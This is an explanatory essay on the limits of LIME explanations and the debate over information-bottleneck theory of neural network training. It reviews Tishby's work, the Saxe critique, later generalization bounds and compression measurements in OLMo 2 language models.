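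Truth still matters for some purposes. Fleisher says that if a bank tells an applicant that it rejected her because her income was low, her income must have driven the decision. This is a problem for one of Oh's replies to Rudin, which is that simple models represent the world imperfectly, so accepting them is much like accepting a surrogate that represents a network imperfectly. The comparison may be fair for a scientist who studies diabetes. But if a bank uses a simple rule to make its decisions, the rule gives the applicant the actual reason for her rejection, even if it is bad at predicting who repays loans, while a surrogate for a network might not give her the actual reason.

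Oh calls his requirement of openness about an explanation's limits "bounded factivity", but he admits that he has not turned it into measurable criteria.

### What LIME leaves out

LIME's linear model leaves out interactions between features. Any function of two on/off features has the form

f = a + b·z₁ + c·z₂ + d·z₁z₂

where d is the interaction, the extra effect of having both features on. With equal weights, LIME splits the interaction evenly and gives the features scores of b + d/2 and c + d/2. On black-and-white images, the two-pixel network's score for "bright" is 12z₁ + 3z₁z₂, which is why the left pixel scored 13.5 and the right pixel 1.5.

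This is harmless if someone asks which pixel contributed more to the score for (1,1), but misleading if they ask whether lighting up the right-hand pixel would raise the score of an all-black image. It would not, even though that pixel's attribution is positive.

Leaving out interactions could be more serious in medicine. Suppose a network outputs 1, predicting a complication, only if a patient takes both of two drugs. LIME gives each drug a score of ½. A doctor who wants to know which prescriptions to review can rely on these scores, but she might also think that stopping one drug would halve the predicted risk, when stopping either would reduce it to zero. She could find this out by running the network without each drug in turn. With 60 features there are 1,770 pairs to test, which is feasible, but interactions can also involve three or more features.

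LIME also leaves out how the network behaves far from the input. The formula 12 × left + 3 × right is a perfect surrogate near the image (1, 0), where the score for "dark" is always 1, so it is safe to use for small changes to that image. But anyone who applied it to (0, 1) would get 3 for "bright" and expect the wrong label. Similarly, an explanation of one rejected loan application may be enough for that applicant, but a regulator cannot use it to determine whether the bank's network treats older applicants worse in general.

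Some of LIME's copies may also be unlike anything that occurs in reality. *Position* (2026) points out that LIME changes features independently, even when they depend on one another in the world. For example, it may create a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years of work experience. The network's output for such a person may be arbitrary, but it still affects the coefficients. This can mislead someone who wants to know how the network treats real applicants, though it does little harm if the features are nearly independent in real data. It does no harm if an engineer wants to know how the network handles nonsensical entries.

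A dishonest bank could exploit this by building a system that judges realistic applications by gender and unrealistic ones by income. If most of LIME's copies were unrealistic, the explanation would show income and hide the discrimination. According to *SIDEs*, Slack and colleagues made LIME and SHAP hide the feature that mattered most to a classifier in a 2020 study.

Finally, LIME leaves out everything that happens inside the network. If two networks give the same outputs for all the perturbed copies of an input, LIME gives them the same explanation, even if one has a hundred layers and the other has two. This does not matter to someone who only wants to know how the output changes across those copies, since the answer is the same for both networks. For that question, a surrogate need not compute its outputs the way the network does.

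The omission of internal neurons from LIME's scores matters to an engineer who wants to repair a network by editing it. In the two-pixel network, the third neuron of the first hidden layer lowers the score for "bright" whenever the left pixel is darker than the right one. The engineer cannot tell from LIME's scores for (1,1) that this neuron exists, and would have to look inside the network to find it.

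## How the information plane describes training

Information-plane analysis mostly describes a network's hidden layers, which LIME's scores don't describe. Each layer is a point in the plane. Its horizontal coordinate is I(X;T), the mutual information between the input X and the layer's activations T, and its vertical coordinate is I(T;Y), the mutual information between T and the label Y. The points move as training changes the weights.

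The pairing of these two quantities comes from earlier work on how to summarize data.

### Compressing the input while keeping the label

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, asked how to shorten a signal, X, without losing what matters in it. One of their examples is recorded speech. A transcript takes far fewer bits than the recording and keeps all the words, so it is a good summary of what the speaker said, but it is much less useful for identifying the speaker. Which parts of X are relevant therefore depends on a second variable, Y, which the user has to choose.

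The information bottleneck is the problem of finding the summary T of X that minimizes

I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y)

The first term is a penalty that counts the bits the summary keeps about the input, and the second is a reward that counts the bits it keeps about the label. The weight β sets the trade-off between them. If β is 5, keeping one more bit about the label justifies keeping up to five more bits about the input. If β is 0, information about the label has no weight, and the best summary is the same for every input. As β grows, the best summary keeps more of the detail that helps to predict the label.

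In the two-pixel task, the four images are equally likely and the label says whether the left pixel is bright. Here are four possible summaries:

| What the summary keeps | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Value to minimize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The right pixel | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The left pixel | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| Both pixels | 2 | 1 | 2 − β |

The best choice is to keep nothing if β is below 1 and only the left pixel if β is above 1. Keeping both is never best, because the right pixel adds one bit of information about the input but none about the label.

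The tradeoff is more gradual when the input does not fully determine the label. Suppose the probability of "bright" is 0 for the image (0, 0), 0.1 for (0, 1), 0.9 for (1, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). The left pixel then provides about 0.71 bits of information about the label, and both pixels together provide about 0.77. Keeping the right pixel still adds one bit of information about the input, but it now also adds about 0.05 bits about the label, so keeping both pixels is better than keeping only the left one if β is above about 19.

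The amount of information a summary carries about the input limits how much it can carry about the label. These limits form a curve in the information plane called the bottleneck bound. When the label is partly random, each point on the curve represents the best summary for one value of β, and the slope there is 1/β.

A summary may also involve chance, so that the same input sometimes gets one code and sometimes another. Tishby and colleagues proved that the best summary satisfies

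p(t|x) = [ p(t) / Z(x, β) ] · exp(−β · D[ p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t) ])

Here p(t|x) is the probability that input x gets code t, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the label probabilities for code t are from those for input x and is zero if the two are the same. Inputs with the same label probabilities therefore get the same codes, however different they look.

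### What each layer passes on

In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015), Tishby and Zaslavsky treated every layer of a network as a summary of the input. Each layer receives only the activations of the layer before it, so the layers form what mathematicians call a Markov chain:

Y → X → T₁ → T₂ → … → Ŷ

T₁ and T₂ are the activations of the first two hidden layers, and Ŷ is the network's output. The data-processing inequality says that information can only stay the same or shrink along such a chain:

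I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ … ≥ I(X;Ŷ)

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(Ŷ;Y)

In the two-pixel network, both hidden layers and the pair of output scores carry the full 2 bits of information about the input. Only the last step, choosing the label with the higher score, reduces this to 1 bit. The information about the label is 1 bit throughout. If the first hidden layer had encoded only the right pixel, no later layer could have recovered the left one.

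The data processing inequality compares different layers at one point in training. It does not imply that any layer loses information as training continues, so a fall in I(X;T) over time would be a separate finding. It also doesn't show whether later layers can use the information they receive. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, points out that a layer may contain all the information about the label while the rest of the network cannot access it. A high I(T;Y) is therefore necessary for accurate predictions but does not guarantee them.

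Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that each layer should keep as much information about the label as possible and as little as possible about the layer before it. They also argued that networks have to compress their inputs in order to generalize. Their argument uses an earlier result about estimating I(T;Y) from n training examples, in which the possible error grows in proportion to

K · |Y| / √n

where K is the number of different values that the summary can take and |Y| is the number of labels. For example, if a summary has 4,096 possible values, 1,000 training examples leave most of the values without a single example. With 64 possible values, there are about 16 examples for each. Tishby and Zaslavsky replaced K with 2 to the power I(X;T), so that every bit of compression halves the possible error.

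This is a good reason to want compression, but it does not show that compression is necessary. The formula only limits the worst-case error, so a network with a high limit may still have a low error. Tishby and Zaslavsky had no measurements. They drew a hypothetical path through the layers of a typical network, and saw no reason to believe that existing training algorithms would reach the best point on the curve.

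### The experiment of 2017

Two years later, *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) measured both quantities during training. It used a task with few enough possible inputs to run the network on all of them.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Input | 12 on/off values, giving 4,096 equally likely patterns |
| Label | 0 or 1, each about half the time |
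| Network | Fully connected, with up to seven layers |
| Activation function | Hyperbolic tangent (tanh), with a sigmoid in the last layer |
| Training | Stochastic gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, with no explicit regularization |
| Length of training | Up to about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training examples |
| Training examples | A random 5%, 45% or 85% of the patterns |
| Repetitions | 50, each with new starting weights and new training examples |
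| Measurement | 30 equal bins between −1 and 1 for each neuron |

The 12 values represent points spread evenly over a sphere. The rule for the label ignores rotations, so patterns that are rotations of each other have the same label probabilities. This sorts the 4,096 patterns into 64 groups. It takes 12 bits to identify a pattern but at most 6 to identify its group, so a layer could discard at least half of its information about the input without losing any information about the label.

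The rule computes a number f(x) from the pattern and compares it with a threshold θ. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby then made the label slightly random:

p(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ · (f(x) − θ)))

The chosen γ was large enough that the pattern still carried about 0.99 bits about the label. The randomness matters because mutual information cannot distinguish a simple deterministic rule from a complicated one. For example, I(X;Y) is exactly 1 bit whether the label depends on one input value or the rule gives label 1 to an arbitrary half of the patterns. With a soft threshold, the label probabilities also show how close each pattern is to the boundary between the labels.

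Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby give the layer widths as 12-10-7-5-4-3-2 in the text but as 12-10-8-6-4-2-1 in the caption of their main chart, while Geiger describes the network as having hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also write that they binned "arctan" outputs, which is probably a slip, since tanh, not arctan, has values between −1 and 1. They do not state the learning rate or batch size in the main text, although both affect the noise that they think causes compression.

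### From activations to a point in the plane

To place a layer in the plane, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby ran all 4,096 patterns through the network and replaced each activation with the number of its bin. The state of a layer with five neurons is then a list of five bin numbers. In the calculation, two patterns that produce the same list are indistinguishable at that layer.

A network with fixed weights always gives the same activations for the same input, so H(T|X) is 0 and I(X;T) is the entropy of the lists. I(T;Y) measures how much the list reduces uncertainty about the label, using label probabilities averaged over the patterns that produce each list. Both calculations use every pattern, including those kept out of training, so I(T;Y) concerns the whole task and not just the training examples.

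A made-up layer with one tanh neuron shows how its point can move. Suppose that its inputs are the four black-and-white images of the two-pixel task:

| Stage of training | Outputs for (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | Images per occupied bin | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.01, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | −0.90, −0.88, 0.91, 0.99 | 2, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| End | −0.99, −0.98, 0.98, 0.99 | 2, 2 | 1 | 1 |

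At the start, all four outputs fall into one bin, so the layer appears to carry no information. By the middle of training, the neuron separates dark images from bright ones and also happens to separate the two bright ones. At the end, the two bright images share a bin, which lowers I(X;T) by half a bit and leaves I(T;Y) unchanged. Compression in the 2017 experiment means only that more patterns share the same list of bins. The four outputs are still different numbers at the end, and researchers disagree about whether a fall in I(X;T) of this kind shows that the layer has lost information.

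### A short rise and a long fall

At the start of training, the layers near the input carried most of the information about both the pattern and the label, since even random weights preserve it. The deeper layers carried much less information about the label, I(T;Y), but this rose during the first few hundred epochs as the network learned to fit the training examples.

The paths then turned left in the information plane as I(X;T) began to fall. This compression was slow, continuing across the layers for thousands of epochs until the points stopped moving, and I(X;T) fell fastest in the deepest layers. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby put the turn at around epoch 350, so more than 95% of a 10,000-epoch run came after it. The 50 networks started from different weights and trained on different examples, but their paths were so similar that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby averaged them.

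During the long phase, the change in label information depended on the number of training examples. It mostly continued to rise with 85% of the patterns (about 3,480), but fell substantially as the layers compressed with only 5% (about 205). Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby call this decline overfitting and say compression largely caused it by removing relevant information as it simplified the layers.

### Five claims and their predictions

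The 2017 paper quickly became influential. Geiger counted more than 700 citations by 2020, when the paper had still not passed peer review. It makes at least five claims, and some could be true even if others are false, though people often discuss them as a single theory.

| Claim | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Training has two phases | Networks trained by stochastic gradient descent first gain information about the label and later lose information about the input |
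| Gradient noise causes compression | Compression starts when noise begins to dominate the gradients, and should disappear if each step uses all the training examples |
| Compression explains generalization | Other things being equal, networks that compress more do better on new inputs, and networks that compress nothing do badly |
| Layers approach the bottleneck bound | A trained layer cannot carry less about the input without also carrying less about the label |
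| Depth speeds up compression | Each additional hidden layer greatly reduces the number of epochs needed |

The evidence for two phases is clear in the networks tested. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found similar paths with a second rule that had no rotational symmetry, and suggested that the two phases are a general property of this kind of training. They called for tests on larger problems, and researchers who ran them have reported conflicting results.

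To support the claim about noise, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby looked at the gradients. Each training step uses only a small batch of examples, so the gradient, which estimates the slope of the loss, varies from batch to batch. Early in training, in what they call the drift phase, the average gradient was much larger than this variation, and the weights moved steadily in one direction. Later, in the diffusion phase, the variation was much larger than the average, and the weights wandered almost at random. The change between phases came at about the same epoch as the turn in the information plane.

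In their explanation, the weights drift during the diffusion phase among settings that keep the training error low, until they are as random as that constraint allows. This is supposed to make the input as uncertain as possible given the layer, raising H(X|T). Since I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) and H(X) stays at 12 bits, I(X;T) has to fall.

The step from random weights to an uncertain input is doubtful. The 2017 paper asserts it and leaves the rigorous analysis for elsewhere. Random weights make it uncertain which network training might produce, but H(X|T) depends on how well one particular network separates its inputs. A network with very random weights may still give every input different activations, as the first layers did at the start of training.

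Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), provides more evidence about the timing (the 2017 paper spells the name "Schwartz-Ziv"). Shwartz-Ziv varied the batch size and found a roughly linear relationship between when the gradients changed and when compression began. This would be expected if noise caused compression, but both changes might also happen because the network has finished fitting the training examples. Removing the noise and seeing whether compression stops would be more informative. On a standard set of handwritten digits, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) found the same change in the gradients and argued that this was enough for compression to occur. They did not measure information on that task, so the argument relies on the causal claim it is meant to support.

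The claim about generalization matters most, because it would explain why networks work on new inputs. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that compression was largely responsible for the lack of overfitting in deep learning. Their own results complicate this, because the networks trained on 5% of the patterns compressed and got worse. With more training examples, the layers ended up with more information about the label, but the middle layers also had more about the input. At most, then, compression helps when there are enough examples for a network to learn which details are irrelevant.

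Shwartz-Ziv's thesis supports the claim with a theorem. With probability 1 − δ, the gap between the error on m training examples and the expected error satisfies

gap² ≤ [ 2^I(X;T) + log(2/δ) ] / (2m)

With 10,000 examples and a δ of 0.05, a layer that carries 12 bits about the input has a maximum gap of about 0.45, and one that carries 6 bits has a maximum gap of about 0.06. While the first term dominates, removing one bit improves the guarantee as much as doubling the number of examples. The theorem assumes very high-dimensional inputs with a particular statistical structure, so these numbers only illustrate the formula.

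Like the argument from 2015, the theorem gives only an upper limit, so it cannot show that a network without compression will generalize badly. Shwartz-Ziv acknowledges another difficulty, which is that a network learns its layers from the same examples it is trying to fit, and this can cause considerable overfitting. He replies that the diffusion phase prevents this overfitting. The explanation of generalization therefore also depends on the claim about gradient noise.

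Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby used the equation for the best summary to test whether trained layers approach the bottleneck bound. For each layer, they took the measured label probabilities p(y|t), calculated the ideal p(t|x) for many values of β, and picked the β that came closest to the layer's actual behaviour. Five layers lay very close to the curve, and deeper layers had smaller values of β, as expected. Wide layers fit the claim less well. In another experiment, the first hidden layer had 12 neurons and still carried all the information about the input in the plotted runs. Since 6 bits are enough for this task, that layer was at least 6 bits from the bound. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby report that all the hidden layers compress given enough training.

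In the other experiment, they tested the effect of depth by training networks with one to six hidden layers on 80% of the patterns, again 50 times each. The network with one hidden layer still had little information about the label after 10,000 epochs, whereas the output layer of the network with six had all of it within 400 epochs.

They explain this with the mathematics of diffusion. Random wandering increases entropy only logarithmically with time, so the number of epochs grows exponentially with the amount of compression. Several small compressions are then much faster than a large one:

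exp(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … ) ≫ exp(Δ₁) + exp(Δ₂) + …

where each Δ is the compression that one layer adds. If one layer has to compress by 6 units, the time is proportional to e⁶, or about 403. If three layers compress by 2 units each, it is proportional to 3e², or about 22.

The measured benefit of depth is large, but much of it may come from faster fitting rather than compression. The six-layer network had all the label information by epoch 400, while compression in the main experiment began only around epoch 350. The thesis also reports a weaker relationship than the exponential one. The time to reach 98% accuracy was inversely proportional to about the 1.8th power of the number of layers, so doubling the number of layers made training about 3.5 times faster.

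## Whether training compresses information about the input

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, tested three claims from the 2017 paper: that training has two phases, that gradient noise causes compression, and that compression explains generalization. They concluded that none holds in general. They had presented an earlier version at a conference in 2018, and the dispute with Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby began while that version was under review.

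### Replacing tanh with ReLU

Saxe and colleagues first tested the two phases by running the original code on the original task. They reproduced the earlier result, in which tanh layers first gained information about the input and then lost it. They then replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers. ReLU has no upper limit, so bins between −1 and 1 no longer covered all the activations, and they instead used 100 equal bins between the smallest and largest activations that occurred during training. In every ReLU layer, I(X;T) rose during training and never fell.

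The result also held in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, where the information was estimated by assuming a little noise in the activations instead of sorting them into bins. The tanh layers compressed again, but in the ReLU network only the final layer did, and its neurons used a sigmoid, which levels off at 0 and at 1. A third way of estimating the information and several other activation functions gave the same pattern. Functions that level off at both ends can produce a compression phase, while ReLU, which is flat only on the negative side, did not produce one in these tests. Many networks used in practice have ReLU neurons, so this is a large exception to a supposedly general property of training.

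### How saturation lowers the binned information

A tanh neuron saturates when its input is so far from zero that its output is close to 1 or −1 and barely changes with the input. A single neuron with four possible inputs shows how this affects binned information. The input X is −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability, the neuron computes tanh(wX), and its output falls into bins of width 0.5, with boundaries at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The table gives the results for this neuron and for a ReLU neuron, max(0, wX), with bins of the same width.

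| Weight w | tanh outputs | Binned information | ReLU outputs | Binned information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.29, −0.10, 0.10, 0.29 | 1 bit | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 | 0 bits |
| 0.3 | −0.72, −0.29, 0.29, 0.72 | 2 bits | 0, 0, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.81 bits |
| 2 | −1.00, −0.96, 0.96, 1.00 | 1 bit | 0, 0, 2, 6 | 1.5 bits |

With the smallest weight, the two positive tanh outputs share a bin, and so do the two negative ones. The middle weight spreads the four outputs over four bins. The largest weight pushes them into the two outermost bins, and the information falls back to 1 bit. If training starts with small weights and enlarges them, the neuron's binned information rises and then falls, as in the table.

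The tanh neuron appears to compress its input but loses no information about it. Its four outputs differ at every weight, so the exact output determines the input, and the exact value of I(X;T) is always 2 bits. The ReLU neuron does lose information, because it maps both −3 and −1 to 0. Its exact I(X;T) is 1.5 bits at every weight, but the binned value only rises.

Saxe and colleagues analysed a similar neuron with normally distributed inputs and 30 bins. As the weight grew, the binned information of the tanh neuron rose and then fell towards 1 bit, while that of the ReLU neuron grew without limit. They also found that the activations in their replication of the 2017 network moved into the saturated range during training.

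Saturation may also help explain why the second phase is so slow. The slope of tanh is about 0.92 when wX is 0.3, but only about 0.00002 when wX is 6. Gradient descent multiplies by this slope when it updates the weights behind a neuron, so a saturated neuron passes back almost no gradient and training slows down. The 2017 paper attributed the slowness to random wandering of the weights.

### Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's reply

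Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on the conference's public review page under the title "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together" (quoted in Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021, *Information Bottleneck*). They accused Saxe and colleagues of not knowing how to estimate mutual information correctly, and presented a ReLU network that went through both phases. Saxe and colleagues then added the two other kinds of estimate and still found no compression phase in ReLU layers. Noshad and colleagues later tried a new estimator on the ReLU counterexample and saw two phases.

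The reply was right that the result can depend on how the information is estimated. This is also a problem for the 2017 paper, whose curves were estimated by simple binning. A ReLU network that compresses would refute the claim that such networks never do, but it would not restore the claim that two phases are a general property of training, because one well-measured exception is enough to refute that claim. The updated paper by Saxe and colleagues makes the weaker claim that functions like ReLU "do not always compress".

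Lorenzen and colleagues tried to resolve the disagreement by using networks whose activations could take only a limited number of values, which let them calculate the mutual information exactly. On the 2017 task, the output layer compressed in every experiment. The last hidden layer also compressed in tanh networks, but the earlier hidden layers did not, and no hidden layer compressed in ReLU networks. They concluded that binning alone did not explain the original finding, but that Saxe and colleagues were right that some networks have no compression phase.

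This conclusion is fair for the networks they studied. They admit that they could be accused of only moving the rounding elsewhere. But the move matters because each layer in their networks receives the rounded values, so both the network and the researcher lose whatever information the rounding removes. Ordinary networks round far less, so the result does not show that their tanh layers also lose information.

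Other researchers have not agreed either. Of the 21 studies that Lorenzen and colleagues sort using a table in Geiger's review, six observed compression, six did not, and nine had mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv himself and Alex Alemi wrote one of the six that did not, a 2020 study of infinitely wide networks. Shwartz-Ziv includes that work in his thesis but still describes the two phases there as the way stochastic gradient descent works.

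### Removing the gradient noise

Saxe and colleagues tested whether gradient noise causes compression by training tanh and ReLU networks in two ways. One used a single randomly chosen example at each step, and the other used the whole training set, which removes the randomness from the updates. The tanh networks compressed about equally in both cases, and the ReLU networks compressed in neither.

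This evidence is more direct than the coincidence in timing that the 2017 paper relied on. Saxe and colleagues also found that, in every case they examined, the gradients went from mostly steady to mostly noisy at some point in training, even in networks that never compressed.

They also reject the theoretical step from random weights to an uncertain input, for the reason given in the previous section.

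### Generalizing without compressing

The claim about generalization is harder to test, because researchers normally have to estimate both the information and the error on new inputs. Saxe and colleagues therefore used linear networks, whose neurons have no activation function. A linear network with any number of layers computes the same function as a single weight matrix W, the product of the weight matrices of all its layers.

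They had one linear network, the teacher, produce the training data. It multiplied random inputs by its weights W₀ and added some noise with variance σ². A second linear network, the student, learned from these examples. The student's expected squared error on new data is then

error = ‖W₀ − W‖² + σ²

The first term is the squared distance between the teacher's weights and the student's, and the second is noise that no student could predict. The information in a hidden layer also has an exact formula if one assumes a fixed amount of noise in the activations. Saxe and colleagues added this noise only in the calculation, not during training or testing.

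One student network, with 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, generalized well, and another overfitted badly, but neither ever compressed. The paper attributes the second student's overfitting to its having as many training examples as inputs. However, it also lists 100 of each for the first student, so one of these numbers is probably a mistake.

Saxe and colleagues also trained the original tanh network on only 30% of the input patterns. It compressed substantially but still overfitted somewhat. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, who review these experiments in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), point out that the network also has a compression phase when it trains on 85% of the patterns. Together, the experiments cover every combination:

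| | Generalized well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | tanh network in the replication | tanh network trained on 30% of the patterns |
| Did not compress | ReLU network, first linear student | Second linear student |

Compression is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization. One example of each combination of compression and generalization is enough to show this, but not to show that compression is useless. It might still help on average, or in tasks unlike these. In the linear experiments, for instance, every input varied by the same amount, and no input was designed to be irrelevant. Saxe and colleagues say that real data may be different, because the inputs that vary most may also be most relevant to the task.

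There is a further difficulty for any simple link between the two. Saxe and colleagues describe linear networks that compute exactly the same outputs, and so generalize identically, but differ in their information about the input. Take a network with one hidden neuron that multiplies a normally distributed input with variance 1 by a weight w. If the analyst assumes noise with variance 1, the neuron carries

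I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + w²)

With w = 1 this is 0.5 bits, and with w = 10 it is about 3.3 bits. If the next weight is ten times smaller in the second network, the two networks give the same output for every input, so the extra 2.8 bits cannot cause any difference in generalization.

### Ignoring the inputs that do not matter

Some tasks require a network to ignore part of its input. If 70 of 100 measurements are pure noise, a network that relies on them will do badly on new data. Saxe and colleagues built this case using a teacher network with zero weights on 70 inputs and ordinary weights on the other 30, then trained a linear student network on the teacher's data.

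The hidden layer's total information about the input did not go through a compression phase. But its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while its information about the 30 relevant ones grew strongly. The fall happened during fitting, not in a separate phase afterwards.

The information plane cannot show whether a layer has lost information about irrelevant parts of the input, because it plots only the total information about the input. Suppose that a layer for the two-pixel task has separate neurons for the left pixel, which determines the label, and the right pixel, which does not. Early in training, the layer carries 0.2 bits about the left pixel and 0.5 about the right. By the end, it carries 1 bit about the left and 0.1 about the right. The total has risen from 0.7 to 1.1 bits, so the layer's point has moved to the right in the plane, even though the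 layer has lost most of its information about the irrelevant pixel.

This experiment supports part of the idea behind the theory, since the student did learn to discard irrelevant details. It does not support the claims that this happens in a long second phase or that a fall in I(X;T) indicates it.

### What Kawaguchi and colleagues proved

Shwartz-Ziv's thesis supported the expectation that compression helps with a mathematical bound on the generalization gap that shrinks as I(X;T) falls. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2023) treats this bound as a conjecture because its proof was incomplete. The bound also assumes that the layers are fixed before anyone sees the training examples. The paper cites a counterexample by Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues showing that the bound can fail when a network learns its layers from those examples.

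The old formula fails for a layer with one on/off neuron that has memorized 10,000 training images. The neuron switches on for the training images with label 1 and stays off for everything else, so the training error is zero. If the number of possible images is enormous and half of them have label 1, the neuron is off for practically every new image. The network is then wrong half the time, and the gap between training and test error is 0.5. But because the neuron is almost always off, the layer discards nearly all information about the input. I(X;T) is therefore close to 0, and at 95% confidence the old formula gives a maximum gap of about 0.015.

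Kawaguchi and colleagues repair the bound by adding a term for this kind of memorizing. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, they prove that with high probability

gap ≲ √( [ I(X;T|Y) + I(θ;S) ] / n )

Here n is the number of training examples, S is the training set, and θ is the weights up to the layer in question. I(θ;S) measures how much those weights depend on which examples are in the training set. It would be very large for the memorizing neuron, whose weights have to store thousands of images.

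The other term, I(X;T|Y), is the information that the layer keeps about the input beyond what it says about the label:

I(X;T|Y) = I(X;T) − I(T;Y)

For the two-pixel task, a layer that keeps both pixels has 2 − 1 = 1 bit of this superfluous information, and a layer that keeps only the left pixel has none. The new bound therefore does not penalize a layer for keeping the information needed for the task. It also grows much more slowly than the old bound, where each extra bit doubles the main term under the square root.

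The bound holds for every layer, so one can use the layer that gives the lowest value. Early layers tend to keep more information about the input, while the weights up to a late layer depend more on the training set, so the best layer may be somewhere in between.

This bound supports the idea that discarding irrelevant information can help a network generalize, as long as the network doesn't memorize its training set in the process, but it doesn't show that networks generalize *because* they compress. It is only an upper limit, and Kawaguchi and colleagues say that controlling this information is "not the only or necessary way" to control the error. The bound also doesn't require a compression phase. It concerns how much irrelevant information a trained layer keeps, so a network that never had much satisfies it as well as one that first gained it and then lost it.

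They also address the problem that binning can make information appear to vanish. One can use the binned value in the bound but must add 2C, where C is the most that the loss can change when the bins replace the exact activations. Wider bins lower the information and tend to raise C. In the saturation example with w = 2, the outputs 0.96 and 1.00 share a bin. If the next layer responds almost identically to both, C is small and the bound can use the lower figure of 1 bit with little added. If the next layer multiplies its input by 100, the difference of 0.04 becomes about 4 and may change the predicted label, so the apparent compression does not improve the guarantee. A fall in binned information can therefore be relevant to generalization even when the exact information has not changed, but only if the differences removed by the bins also have little effect on the rest of the network.

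Kawaguchi and colleagues then trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, varying the architecture, batch size and other settings. Networks whose layers kept more information about the input tended to have larger generalization gaps. The rank correlation with the gap was 0.85 for the average information across layers and 0.86 for the best measure that also counted the information in the weights. The difference was larger for linear correlation, where the best measure that ignored the information in the weights reached 0.72 and the best that included it reached 0.85. In a toy task where they held the information about the input roughly constant, no measure had a correlation above about 0.4.

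This is the best evidence so far that compression and generalization go together in realistic image networks. It does not show whether one causes the other, since settings such as the batch size could affect both. A small gap between performance on training images and new images also does not guarantee a good network, because a network that had learned nothing would do equally badly on both.

### Larger networks and language models

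Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, studied a convolutional network as it learned to classify handwritten digits. They found several fitting and compression phases in one training run. The phases seemed to depend on whether the loss was falling at an increasing, steady, or decreasing rate. This network did compress, but not in the simple two-phase sequence that the 2017 paper described.

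The most striking support for the original picture comes from language models. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) uses OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish copies saved at many points during training. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), so at the simplest level of the analysis, X is the current token and Y is the next one.

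Conklin and colleagues ran each saved copy on 10,000 samples of web text. They scaled every list of activations to the same length and recorded which of a set of random directions it pointed towards, giving partial weight to nearby directions. They used these records to calculate the two kinds of information, which they averaged over all the layers. The method ignores the length of the activations, so an overall increase in their size cannot change the result, whereas it can with fixed bins.

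In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the current token and information about the next token both rose early in training. Roughly when the loss began to level off, information about the current token started to fall slowly and did so for most of the remaining training, while information about the next token stayed high. The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the initial rise, but then fluctuated and drifted slowly away from the bottleneck bound.

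The models match the theory less closely when X and Y cover more than one token. When Conklin and colleagues measured information about groups of three or four tokens, the models lost information about the following text as well as the preceding text. They suggest that a model can hardly compress one without the other because both come from the same language. That is plausible, but Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described a similar loss of information about both X and Y as overfitting when it happened in their networks trained on little data.

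The claim that these models approach "optimal compression" also depends on how optimality is measured. Conklin and colleagues use the ratio I(T;Y) / I(X;T), which is 1 when all the information a representation holds about the input is also information about the output. They acknowledge that the true bottleneck curve can be stricter than this, and that their entropy figure is meant for comparing models on the same text and does not estimate the true entropy of the activations. They directly measured groups of at most four tokens, although the models could use up to 512 tokens of context.

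Across 47 language models, this ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks. Models with less information about the current token also tended to perform better, but the correlation was weaker, at −0.38. How much the activations revealed about whether people had preferred or rejected an answer predicted performance better than either measure, with a correlation of 0.76. Which information a model keeps may therefore matter more than how much it discards. However, the models also differ in their training data and methods, and the study did not test whether making a model compress more improves its performance.

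The design of language models gives some reason to doubt that they compress very far. Most are transformers, in which a layer adds its result to what it received instead of replacing it:

new activations = old activations + f(old activations)

Information in the old activations tends to survive unless f cancels it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points to residual connections as an obstacle to compression, and cites evidence of very rich information even in the late layers of language models. This is consistent with the slow decline in OLMo 2, since a layer can lose some information about the current token and still keep much that the next prediction does not need.

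## What the estimates of mutual information measure

Studies of compression disagree partly because they use the same name for different quantities. In an ordinary network, the exact value of I(X;T) usually stays constant during training, so a curve that rises and falls depends on the estimation method. Some researchers have changed the networks so that the exact value can vary, while others have worked out what the estimates actually measure.

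### Why the exact value does not change

An ordinary network is deterministic, meaning that chance plays no part in computing its activations, so I(X;T) is simply their entropy, H(T).

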